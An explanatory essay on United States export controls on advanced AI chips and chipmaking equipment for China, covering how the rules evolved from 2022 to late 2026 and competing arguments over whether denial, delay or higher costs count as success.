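# United States chip export controls on China as a test of denying AI capability to a rival

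## What the United States restricts, and how the rules work

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Reuters, in *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, described the first rules as the biggest shift in decades in US policy on technology exports to China. BIS has revised the rules repeatedly since.

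The record of these controls helps show how reliably one country can withhold AI capability from another that is rich and determined to have it. Strict denial means the rival never gets the capability. A control that falls short of that may still delay the rival or make the capability more expensive. The details of the rules matter because a chip company can keep selling if a definition leaves a small gap, and a buyer can get chips through a single country that the rules leave out.

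### Why chips

Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* divides AI development into building a model, training it on data, and obtaining fast enough hardware. Governments have little control over the first two, because researchers publish their methods, and code and data can cross borders online in seconds. Chips are easier to control because they have to be manufactured and shipped, and AI developers need many of them.

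The controls target chips because AI developers need compute, the computing power used to train and run models. In training, developers adjust a model's billions of numerical parameters by running large amounts of text or other data through it. In inference, they run the finished model to answer users. A large training run can take 10^25 arithmetic operations or more. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs at most about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so one H100 would need about 320 years to perform 10^25. Ten thousand could do it in twelve days at full speed, or in about a month at a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed.

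Training requires chips that calculate quickly and exchange their results quickly, because each chip can do only a small fraction of the work. For inference, fast memory often matters more than fast arithmetic, because a chatbot generates its answer piece by piece and the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for every piece. A chip can therefore be poor for training but good for inference, and a regulator who measures only arithmetic will miss the difference.

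Very few companies can supply this hardware. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. For the finest circuits it needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. China cannot buy EUV machines and relies on older ones that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea, and Micron, in the United States, dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data. All of these companies are from the United States or countries friendly to it.

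Most advanced chips are made abroad, and American law would not normally govern what a Taiwanese factory sells to a Chinese customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extends its reach through the foreign direct product rule. If a company makes an item abroad using certain American technology or software, or in a plant with major American equipment, BIS can treat the item as subject to US export law. Mondaq explains that this applies even if the product contains no American parts and never passes through the United States. Since chip designers and factories almost everywhere use American design software and tools, the rule gives BIS a legal claim over most of the world's advanced chips.

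### Finished chips and the machines that make them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies its controls in two layers. The first covers finished AI chips and the servers that contain them, to restrict the ability of organisations in China to buy advanced compute. The second covers the equipment, parts, software and skilled help that go into chip factories, to restrict China's ability to make equivalent chips itself. BIS stated both purposes in an April 2024 notice.

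The controls on chips and on chipmaking equipment would each be weak without the other. If BIS blocked only the sale of finished chips, Chinese designers would gain a protected home market, which they could supply if they had good enough factories. Chinese AI companies would keep buying from Nvidia if BIS blocked only the equipment. The chip controls also work faster, hurting buyers as soon as their stocks run short. A factory denied new equipment can run for years on the machines it already owns, and falls behind only as its foreign competitors move to finer circuits.

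Legally, both layers require exporters to apply for a licence rather than banning exports outright, and BIS announces in advance how it will treat applications. For most controlled goods bound for China, it applies a "presumption of denial", meaning that it expects to refuse. The exception is chip-making equipment going to factories in China whose owners are headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries, for which BIS judges applications case by case. BIS also keeps the Entity List, a register of organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined at times by the Treasury, can add a name by majority vote but needs unanimity to remove one. Because officials have discretion at every point, the US government can loosen the controls without changing the thresholds.

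### October 2022: speed and connections

The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), controlled a chip if it met both of two conditions. The chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, across all its inputs and outputs combined. Its processing speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, also had to be 4,800 or more. The bureau gave two examples of chips exactly at the 4,800 threshold, one that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

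The condition on connections made technical sense because developers train large models on thousands of linked chips. But a manufacturer could keep a chip's full arithmetic speed, slow its connections to below 600 gigabytes a second, and sell it to China without a licence, as Nvidia did with the H800.

BIS added a control on supercomputers. It defined these as systems capable of at least 100,000 trillion 64-bit operations a second, or 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). An exporter needed a licence even for less powerful chips if it knew they would go into such a machine in China. BIS also widened its foreign product rule for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including the National University of Defense Technology, the server maker Sugon and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek.

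For the second layer, BIS drew three lines around factories in China, one for each main type of chip:

- logic chips, which do the calculating, at a production node of 16 or 14 nanometres or less, or with non-planar transistors (a three-dimensional design)
- NAND flash memory, used for storage, with 128 layers or more
- DRAM, the working memory of computers, at a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less

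Exporters needed a licence for any item covered by US export law if they knew it would help to develop or produce chips at a factory above any of these lines. BIS also listed certain advanced machines that needed a licence for export to China regardless of the factory. American citizens and companies needed a licence to service equipment or arrange deliveries for factories above the lines, even where US export law did not cover the equipment. This last rule mattered because modern chip-making machines need constant attention from their makers' engineers.

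The rule took effect in stages, starting with equipment on 7 October and ending with finished chips on the 21st. Companies later complained about the haste. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied in its October 2023 *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* that a six-month delay would have given buyers in China time to acquire key machines and stockpile parts for supercomputers. In January 2023, BIS extended the controls to Macau, a Chinese territory with its own customs regime, through another amendment, also titled *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

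### Working out a chip's TPP

The product of speed and bit length later acquired a name, total processing performance (TPP), and it remains the main yardstick in the rules. For the H100 the sum is short:

989 trillion operations a second × 16 bits = a TPP of about 15,800.

The H100's TPP is more than three times the threshold of 4,800. The H20, which Nvidia later designed for the Chinese market, performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. This gives it a TPP of 2,368, roughly half the threshold and 15 per cent of the H100's. The A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip from 2020, has a TPP of 4,992 and connections of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. BIS evidently set its 2022 thresholds just low enough to cover the A100.

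Multiplying by bit length prevents an easy evasion. Chips work faster on shorter numbers. An H100, for example, performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If the threshold applied to raw speed, whether a chip exceeded it would depend on which figure the manufacturer advertised. Under the TPP formula, the doubled speed and halved bit length cancel out. When they do not, BIS uses the highest result.

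BIS can also add up TPP across chips to set limits for whole data centres. In November 2026, it acted against Chinese firms' remote use of chips abroad, setting the limit at a total of 12 million TPP, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is the combined TPP of about 760 H100s.

TPP does not account for memory. Two chips with the same TPP may differ widely in how fast they can fetch a model's parameters, and so in how well they run the model for users. The 2022 rule and its 2023 successor therefore measured a chip's value for training much better than its value for inference.

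### October 2023: density in place of connections

A year after the first rule, BIS removed the condition on connection speed. A TPP of 4,800 alone was now enough to bring a chip under control, and the H800 lost its exemption. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) describes the second change, a new measure called performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres.

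BIS introduced density because a buyer might get round the TPP limit by using many smaller chips. If an H100 were divided into eight chips, each would have a TPP of just under 2,000, far below 4,800, but the buyer could wire them together. An H100 has about 814 square millimetres of silicon and so a density of about 19. Each smaller chip would have the same density, so a density limit could still catch it.

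BIS then set two bands. The upper band covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any chip with both a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The lower band, whose limits Export Compliance Daily reported, also has two ways to qualify. The table applies the tests to the H100 and the H20, which use silicon of the same size.

| Test | A chip needs a licence for China if it has | H100 (TPP 15,824, density 19.4) | H20 (TPP 2,368, density 2.9) |
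|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | TPP of 4,800 or more, and connections of 600 gigabytes a second or more | Yes | No |
| October 2023, upper band | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more | Yes | No |
| October 2023, lower band | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 with density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Already in the upper band | No |

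The H20 falls short of the first part of the lower band by 32 points of TPP and of the second part by 0.3 points of density. Export Compliance Daily quoted BIS as saying that it set the lower band because weaker chips were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". For some chips, BIS offered a lighter procedure in which the exporter notified BIS and learned within 25 days whether it could ship without a full licence.

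The other changes extended the rules to more countries and buyers. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) counted 43 countries to which the licence requirement now applied, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam and Kazakhstan. They were chosen to hinder the routing of chips through third countries. BIS presumed approval for exports to most countries not under a US arms embargo, and presumed denial for exports to embargoed countries, including China. It also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to a company if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China or another embargoed country. A Chinese firm could no longer buy chips through a branch in Singapore without a licence, but it could still rent chips there that belonged to someone else.

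A companion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), extended controls to more chip-making machines. *Higher Fences* observed that the additions appeared to match restrictions Japan and the Netherlands had recently adopted. Agreement with those two governments matters a good deal to the second layer, because when only American suppliers stop selling, a Chinese factory can look for a Japanese or Dutch machine that does the same job.

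### December 2024 and January 2025: memory, then the whole world

On 2 December 2024 BIS put export controls on high-bandwidth memory, a part of the AI chip that TPP does not measure, so that Chinese firms able to produce an AI processor would have trouble getting memory for it. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) lists eight new entries on the US control list, for memory, chip-making equipment and related software and technology, and changes to eight existing ones. BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List on the same day. Most were Chinese, though Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* reports that they included Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean companies.

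BIS also wrote two new foreign product rules for equipment. One requires a licence to send a group of particularly advanced machines to any destination in China. The other requires a licence to send nearly all remaining machines on the control list to 16 specially marked organisations, which BIS believes make advanced chips or soon will. Both rules cover machines built abroad that contain even a single American-made chip, and BIS told exporters to presume that every machine contains one. *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* concluded that the rules could now legally reach virtually all the world's chip-making equipment. But BIS exempted shipments from some countries with comparable controls of their own, including Japan and the Netherlands, so it still depended on those governments to restrict their exports.

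BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Earlier controls had started with China and expanded to countries through which chips might leak. The new rule required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, then granted exceptions. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, it sorted countries into tiers, with 18 in the first, and capped the quantity of chips that some data-centre operators could install in each country. Approved operators could avoid applying for every shipment if they met conditions on security and on where they placed their computing power. BIS also controlled the weights, or trained parameters, of the most advanced models, because a rival that obtains them can run a model without training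 it and needs chips only for inference.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but days before the deadline the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. A smaller measure from the same January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), fared better. It set out checks for companies that manufacture and package chips to other firms' designs, to help them avoid producing restricted AI chips for the wrong customer.

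### What officials said the controls were for

In the 2022 rule, BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, improve autonomous systems, and design and test weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones. It also cited surveillance and human rights abuses. BIS therefore intended to "limit the PRC's ability to obtain advanced computing chips", and to limit the further development of AI and supercomputers, for uses contrary to American interests. It intended the equipment controls to limit China's ability to acquire the means of making such chips itself.

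The measures reach much further than their aim. BIS had older controls that applied when an exporter knew of a military use. It said it no longer trusted them because the Chinese government deliberately breaks down barriers between civilian and military research, so an exporter often cannot tell where a chip will end up. BIS therefore restricted sales to the whole country, and a Chinese company that makes a shopping assistant faces the same chip limits as a weapons laboratory. As a result, people now usually judge the policy by the progress of China's commercial AI companies, although BIS did not state slowing commercial AI as an end in itself.

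A year later BIS placed more emphasis on AI. It said that China wanted advanced chips to develop and deploy AI models that would help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies, and it described control of the chips as critical for "preventing or limiting" the development of advanced weapons and surveillance. It also said it wanted to avoid undercutting American technological leadership or interfering unduly with trade. The two aims conflict, because every chip that Nvidia cannot sell in China costs it revenue and leaves a customer for someone else.

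Officials later used firmer language. In May 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, spoke of "keeping the technology out of the hands of our adversaries", according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes a November 2026 passage in which BIS wrote that it wanted to prevent certain foreign actors from using computing power based on American technology to threaten national security. Reuters described the purpose of the whole series of controls differently, as preserving an American lead.

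These statements set different standards. Denial means keeping a technology out of an adversary's hands, so any sizeable leak counts as a failure. Limiting access is a weaker standard, which a policy meets if it leaves China with fewer or worse chips than it would otherwise have had. A lead is relative, so it depends as much on how fast American companies move as on what Chinese companies lack. BIS's 2022 statement of aims gave no figure for how many chips would be too many or how far behind China should stay.

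### Policy changes to November 2026

- 7 October 2022: BIS restricts advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment for China.
- January 2023: BIS extends the controls to Macau.
- 17 October 2023: BIS drops the test of connection speed, adds performance density and widens the list of countries.
- April 2024: BIS corrects and clarifies the October 2023 rules.
- 2 December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory, more equipment and 140 organisations.
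- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule and the checks for chip manufacturers and packagers.
- April to August 2025: the Trump administration stops sales of the H20 to China, then allows them again.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- December 2025: President Trump allows Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200 to China.
- Spring 2026: the Commerce Department begins to issue H200 licences, case by case.
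- 19 November 2026: BIS formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, restricts remote access and requires licences for five more countries, among them Singapore and Malaysia.

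## Three views of what the controls have shown

People who assess the controls mostly agree that Chinese companies have built capable AI models, that these companies complain of a shortage of chips, and that large numbers of restricted chips have reached them anyway. They disagree about what caused these outcomes and what would count as success. Some hold that denial works wherever the United States enforces it, and others that it strengthens China. A middle group expects the controls only to buy time and asks how much.

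The argument is still relevant to policy. On 4 December, two weeks after BIS restricted remote access, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote in *No Red Flags* that they expected more legislation from Congress.

### Denial works where the United States enforces it

Gregory Allen, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, made this case in March 2025 in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations and David Feith of the Hudson Institute have since extended it. Put together, their argument is:

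1. Whoever has the most computing power is likely to lead in AI.
2. China has much less of it than the United States, and its own factories cannot make up the difference.
3. American and allied controls cause a large part of the shortage.
4. Where China has got good chips anyway, it has done so through gaps in the rules and weak enforcement, which the United States could fix.

Conclusion: the United States should tighten the controls, because they work about as well as it enforces them.

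In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), McGuire reached the claim about computing power by elimination. He judged that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, which leaves hardware as the only American advantage. He added that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year since 2018. A country whose chip supply grows more slowly than that falls further behind every year, even if it makes more chips. McGuire expects this to happen to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that designs the country's leading AI chips. He puts its output at a few per cent of Nvidia's.

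Chinese executives supply some of the best evidence of the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in July 2024 that his problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. An Asia Society essay from spring 2026 reports that Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, later had to cap new sign-ups for its coding service at 20 per cent of the earlier daily number because demand had overwhelmed its servers.

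In *AI and the American Dream*, his June testimony to a Senate committee, Feith (2026) cited such complaints, Beijing's protests and the effort Chinese buyers put into smuggling as signs that the policy was having an effect. These signs show that the controls hurt, but they are weaker evidence that China lacks a particular capability, since a company can be short of chips, complain about it and still train a competitive model.

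Feith considers the restrictions on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines the clearest success. The United States has worked with the Netherlands since 2019 to keep these machines out of China. Industry sources told Allen that ASML had been about to ship some in early 2020, and that SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, planned to work with European laboratories to develop its production process around them. The two governments therefore stopped China from getting a capability it was close to having. But this doesn't show that governments can control AI chips equally well, because the machines come from a single supplier, whereas the chips are small, numerous and useful to anyone with a data centre.

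Allen blamed DeepSeek's success largely on the first version of the rules. Former officials told him that the government knew by December 2022 that sales of slightly modified Nvidia chips were defeating the rules' purpose, yet BIS didn't change the limits until October 2023. He also thought BIS was far too small for its job, with fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million to police the country's exports of every civilian product with military uses. He argued that strict rules with large loopholes and weak enforcement were the worst choice available, because the United States would face nearly all the drawbacks of a tough policy and get none of the strategic benefit.

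By June 2026 Feith had identified more gaps in the controls. Chinese companies could rent chips in foreign data centres, and their subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore had apparently been able to buy servers for months. Japanese and Dutch suppliers still sold China chip-making equipment, and BIS was adding names to the Entity List at the slowest rate in a decade.

Defenders of the controls also have replies to the charge that scarcity made Chinese engineers more inventive. Allen offered three:

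- Every leading AI company, American or Chinese, was already pursuing efficiency. DeepSeek's parent, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm, had worked on it before the controls existed.
- The right comparison is with what China would have achieved with all the chips it wanted. Allen thought it entirely possible that China would have been ahead of the United States.
- Nvidia could sell every chip that TSMC made for it, so each chip kept from China went to another customer, usually an American one.

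The point about other customers means that the controls could help American companies even if they did China no harm, but only while chips are scarce.

Feith answered the related charge, that the controls drove China to make its own chips, by pointing out that China succeeded in solar panels, batteries, high-speed rail, electric vehicles and drones without any comparable American restriction. The Asia Society essay dates Beijing's campaign for self-sufficiency in semiconductors to 2014, eight years before the first AI chip rule. Both points show that China didn't need the controls as a reason to try. They leave open whether the controls made it try harder, or made private companies join an effort they had avoided.

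If every chip that gets through counts as a failure of enforcement, no amount of leakage can count against the policy. The claim about enforcement therefore needs evidence that Washington could have enforced the rules much better than it did, with allies willing to help and without sacrifices it was unwilling to make. Allen was cautious about this, writing that controls could "at best slow and disrupt" smuggling and Huawei's chip-making, which is much less than denial.

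None of the three sells chips, but all have served in government, and McGuire and Feith helped make the policy they are judging. McGuire worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, Feith served in both Trump administrations, and Allen worked on AI at the Pentagon.

### Denial strengthens the rival

The opposing case comes from research institutes that are sceptical of trade restrictions and from the company that the restrictions cost most. Daniel Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, doesn't deny that the controls hurt China. Castro, who works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), grants that they delayed projects and forced Chinese companies to accept worse technology. He denies that delay amounts to strategic success. His argument and that of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, fit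 together as follows:

1. No company wants to build a large business on supplies that a foreign government may cut off. Chinese firms that used to prefer American chips therefore invest in alternatives that they can control.
2. The controls give the makers of those alternatives a protected home market. Huawei gains customers, money for research, and programmers who learn to use its chips.
3. Shortage teaches Chinese developers to do more with less, and they can keep using those methods when chips become plentiful.
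4. American companies meanwhile lose the revenue and the developers that sustain their own lead.

On this view, the controls turn China from a dependent customer into a self-sufficient competitor, and the United States loses its influence over China's AI industry.

Huang expects China's dependence to last if the United States permits sales, because AI software is hard to move off Nvidia's chips. Programmers write it with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A company that switches to Huawei's chips has to rewrite and retest much of its software, so it will usually stay with Nvidia if it can. If it is forced to switch, having to redo that work discourages it from coming back. Fortune (2025) reported Huang's complaint that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to nothing. It also reported his view that it was a mistake not to have China's researchers, about half of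 the world's total, building on American technology.

Huang argued in *'I take full responsibility'*, his statement to members of Congress on 1 December 2026, that Washington has more say over who gets advanced technology when the world's AI infrastructure is American. On this argument, selling chips today preserves the power to withhold them later. He compared the situation with 5G mobile networks, in which Huawei became a leading supplier. IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'* quotes his warning that the United States must not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China". Huang accepts some limits, and told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that Americans should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

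Others have argued for sales on similar grounds. In July 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser at the time, defended sales of the H20 as a way to keep Huawei from having the Chinese market to itself. The Asia Society essay, which opposes Paul Triolo's view, describes him as wanting to lift the controls on memory chips entirely and restrict only the most advanced technology, in effect returning to the policy before 2022.

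Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published within days of the release of DeepSeek's R1 model, suggested that the controls might be speeding China up by making its engineers more efficient. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for a similar response among programmers by comparing how often they copied public AI projects to work on them around major American policy announcements. Copying rose by 0.143 copies per project per week for projects associated with China, against 0.012 for American ones. After 2022, Chinese researchers also focused more on compressing models and running them efficiently.

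The pattern fits the theory, but the effect is modest. An increase of 0.143 a week means one extra copy of each project about every seven weeks. Jin and colleagues describe an association and don't claim the controls caused it. Beijing had been encouraging open-source software for years, and Chinese developers had ordinary commercial reasons to work on open models.

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, cited an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that export controls since 2010 had cut the market value of affected American companies by $158 billion and that of the Chinese targets by $18 billion. Revenue at the American companies fell by 8.9 per cent on average. These figures cover more than a decade of controls on many products, so they are weak evidence about AI chips in particular. They also leave out any military advantage, which a government may value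 more than its exporters' losses.

Nvidia did not lose its Chinese sales all at once either. According to CSIS, it earned $17 billion from Chinese customers in the financial year that ended in January 2025, more than two years after the first rule.

Beijing's conduct raises a harder problem for this side. Lifting the restrictions might restore the dependence that Huang describes if they are the reason China buys fewer American chips, but it would restore little if the reason is that the Chinese government wants its own industry. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* (November 2026), Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, blames Washington for creating the competitor it fears. But he also points out that Beijing discourages its companies from buying Nvidia's chips and started a $47 billion semiconductor fund in May 2024.

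President Trump's decision to allow sales of the H200 tested both sides' arguments. Nvidia disclosed in August 2026 that the Chinese government was restricting some purchases, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). McGuire had called China's earlier refusal of the H20 almost certainly a negotiating tactic to win permission for better chips. Feith thought some officials in Beijing might be holding out for better chips while others wanted to make Chinese laboratories rely on Huawei. The longer the refusal lasts, the less convincing it is as a tactic, but Chinese companies could also do without the H200 if they were getting better chips by other routes.

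Huang's case also assumes that China both depends on American chips and can do without them. Selling chips to Chinese companies gives Washington much influence only if they need them, but in that case withholding the chips ought to hurt. The two claims are compatible only if China needs the chips now and won't need them later, so the case depends on how long that need lasts.

The commercial interests on this side are large. Nvidia would profit from access to China, which Huang has called a $50 billion market. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reported Representative Gregory Meeks's account that Huang first denied, then acknowledged under questioning, that some American AI chips had been diverted to China. Nvidia's position has also wavered. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports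 that during the 11 days in November 2026 between Huang's resignation and his return, Nvidia announced it was no longer shipping the H200 to China.

ITIF discloses that it has corporate supporters, and Triolo works for a consultancy that advises businesses. But commercial interest doesn't always favour sales. The Internet Governance Project notes that Micron, the American memory maker, has lobbied for tighter controls on chip-making equipment, which would hold back its Chinese competitors.

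### The controls buy time

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote the best-known version of this argument in January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei (2025) argued that a cheap and capable Chinese model didn't discredit the controls.

He started from the economics of training. Suppose a company finds a method that halves the compute needed for a given result. It could now build for $5 million a model that used to cost $10 million. In practice, Amodei wrote, companies keep spending the $10 million or more and build a better model, because a more intelligent system is worth so much. Efficiency therefore raises what a chip can achieve without reducing the demand for chips. The rest of his argument follows from that:

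1. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars to build.
2. Someone will probably build it in 2026 or 2027, and several American companies will have the chips.
3. Controls can't keep a few tens of thousands of chips from China, but good enforcement may keep it from getting millions.
4. AI systems can help to make better AI systems, so even a temporary lead might become a lasting one.

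Conclusion: the controls are worth having if they hold during the years that matter, whether or not China catches up in some later year.

Amodei called well-enforced controls "the only thing that can prevent China from getting millions of chips". He reasoned that a smuggling business worth $1 billion can stay hidden, but one worth $10 billion or $100 billion would be hard to conceal, and a million chips might be physically difficult to move. Later estimates cast doubt on that reasoning, with those Feith cited in June 2026 ranging from a few hundred thousand smuggled chips to well over a million. But even the high figure would be spread among many buyers, and Amodei was concerned with whether one developer could gather enough chips for one enormous project.

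In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas expected the United States to have about three times as many AI chips as China by the end of 2025, but argued that national totals matter less than whether China can give enough chips to a single laboratory. He thought that in the near term it could, by combining smuggled chips, weakened Nvidia chips and Huawei's products. China could then match the largest American training cluster of the time, which had about 100,000 chips, and perhaps clusters several times larger. This approach would fail only when one leading model needed millions of chips, which he expected by about 2030.

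Harithas and Amodei thus disagree about when the controls will be effective. Amodei's argument depends on their working by 2026 or 2027. Harithas expects them to be weakest in those years and to become strong later, though Chinese factories will by then have had longer to improve.

Neither writer says how much time a given shortage buys. A rough sum helps. Allen cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute, that the computing resources behind AI grow about 4.6 times a year and that better methods make each unit of compute about three times as effective. Multiplied together, that is growth of 13.8 times a year. If a rival has one tenth of the leader's compute and both grow at this rate, the delay is

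log(10) ÷ log(13.8) ≈ 0.88 years, or about ten and a half months.

With one hundredth of the leader's compute, a country would be about 21 months behind. Even a severe shortage would cause only a fairly short delay, because the field moves so fast. This estimate assumes that new methods reach both countries at once and that both supplies of chips grow equally quickly. The delay would lengthen each year if China's supply grows more slowly, as McGuire expects, and shrink if Chinese developers find better methods and keep them secret.

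That calculation applies to training one good model. However quickly a country with a tenth of the chips catches up in quality, it can run that model for only about a tenth as many users. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher then at the RAND Corporation, argued in 2025 that the United States would keep its lead mainly in how widely it could deploy models. He expected Chinese laboratories to produce models close to the best American ones. He also warned that controls take effect with a delay, because companies go on using the chips they already own.

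Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026) accepts that the purpose of the controls is to gain time but doubts that they can do so alone. One reason is smuggling. Another is that developers increasingly improve models through better methods rather than more compute. A third is that countries benefit from AI by spreading it through their economies, for which smaller models often suffice. Chatham House would add other controls, such as limits on who may use advanced models and how many queries they may run, because several barriers would be harder for a rival to get round than one. But each control needs governments to cooperate, and the article describes Washington's recent policy as inconsistent and unpredictable.

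The value of the time also depends on how the United States uses it and what people expect from AI, so the same delay can be a major success or nearly worthless. Amodei hopes that AI will help build better AI. To benefit from that, the United States would need a lead at one particular moment, and a few months might be enough. The Asia Society essay argues for using the time to establish American chips and software in markets around the world, which takes years. The Internet Governance Project doubts that a lead of six or nine months in semiconductors would decide a real conflict between the two countries.

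Amodei has a stake in the controls, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and gains if its Chinese competitors lack chips. Mueller accuses the leading American laboratories as a group of supporting controls to protect themselves from competition. But Amodei's opinion has been steady, and The Korea Times reports that in January 2026 he again argued against selling chips to China. Chatham House, a British institute, writes partly for countries that own neither the leading chips nor the leading models, and advises them not to entrust their security to an American system they don't control.

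### Four standards of success

These writers often seem to contradict each other when they are judging the controls by different standards. They use at least four, and a control can meet one while failing another.

| Standard | The controls succeed if | Evidence that would show it | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capability | China never gets the technology | No working example anywhere in China | Feith, on extreme ultraviolet machines |
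| Later capability | China gets it later than it otherwise would have | The time between comparable models, compared with a world without controls | Amodei; Chatham House |
| Less capability in use | China can run good models for fewer people and tasks | Total computing power, service limits, overloaded servers | Asia Society; Heim |
| Higher cost | China pays more for the same result | Prices of chips, wasted production, extra engineering | Asia Society, on Chinese factories; Castro, who grants it but thinks it insufficient |

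DeepSeek's experience in early 2025 shows how far verdicts on the controls can diverge. The company had released a reasoning model close to the best American models of some months earlier, so the controls had not prevented that capability. After its app became popular, DeepSeek suffered outages and temporarily stopped accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thought a shortage of computing power was far more likely. If he was right, the controls had limited how widely the model could be used. Liang had also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power as others to get the same results, which raised their costs. It is hardest to tell whether the controls delayed the model, because there is no DeepSeek with unlimited chips for comparison.

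Many public arguments switch standards without notice. An impressive Chinese model shows that the controls failed, as critics conclude, only if the aim was to keep China from having such a model at all. Defenders cite complaints and smuggling as evidence that the controls work, which follows only if raising China's costs was enough. Almost any restriction on a useful good will raise its price for the buyer, so raising costs is the easiest standard to meet and the weakest justification for a policy that also costs the United States money.

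Castro and Huang add a test that the four standards leave out, which is how the controls affect American companies and those companies' influence abroad. Feith answers that a large share of China's chip market is the wrong goal, because American chips would help Chinese companies compete with American cloud services and models everywhere else. Both sides say they want American technology to dominate world markets, but they disagree about whether sales to China help or hinder that.

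The judgement also depends on when it is made. The controls could delay China by a year in 2026 and leave it with a stronger chip industry in 2035. In that case, those who say the controls gained time and those who say they strengthened China would both be right.

### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much military risk justifies how much lost trade. Much of the rest depends on facts that the record since 2022 can at least narrow down:

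- **How much computing power did China obtain lawfully?** If most of it came from badly drafted limits and from rented chips, better rules could have stopped much of the flow, as Allen and Feith believe. If companies found a new lawful route each time BIS closed an old one, better drafting offers less.
- **How many chips did smugglers deliver, and could enforcement have stopped them?** Amodei's argument survives the loss of tens of thousands of chips but not of millions in the hands of a few developers. Allen's and Feith's case also requires that more inspectors, or devices that report a chip's location, would make a real difference.
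- **How far can efficiency replace chips?** Brookings and Chatham House give it great weight. Amodei and Allen reply that developers with more chips can use the same methods and gain more from them. Whether the controls caused the efficiency is a separate matter, and the answer affects how much blame they deserve.
- **Can China make enough good chips of its own?** Huang holds that a ban builds up Huawei. Amodei and Feith hold that sales would help China's chip industry and that the controls hold it back. The performance, quantity and cost of Chinese chips should show which effect has been larger so far.
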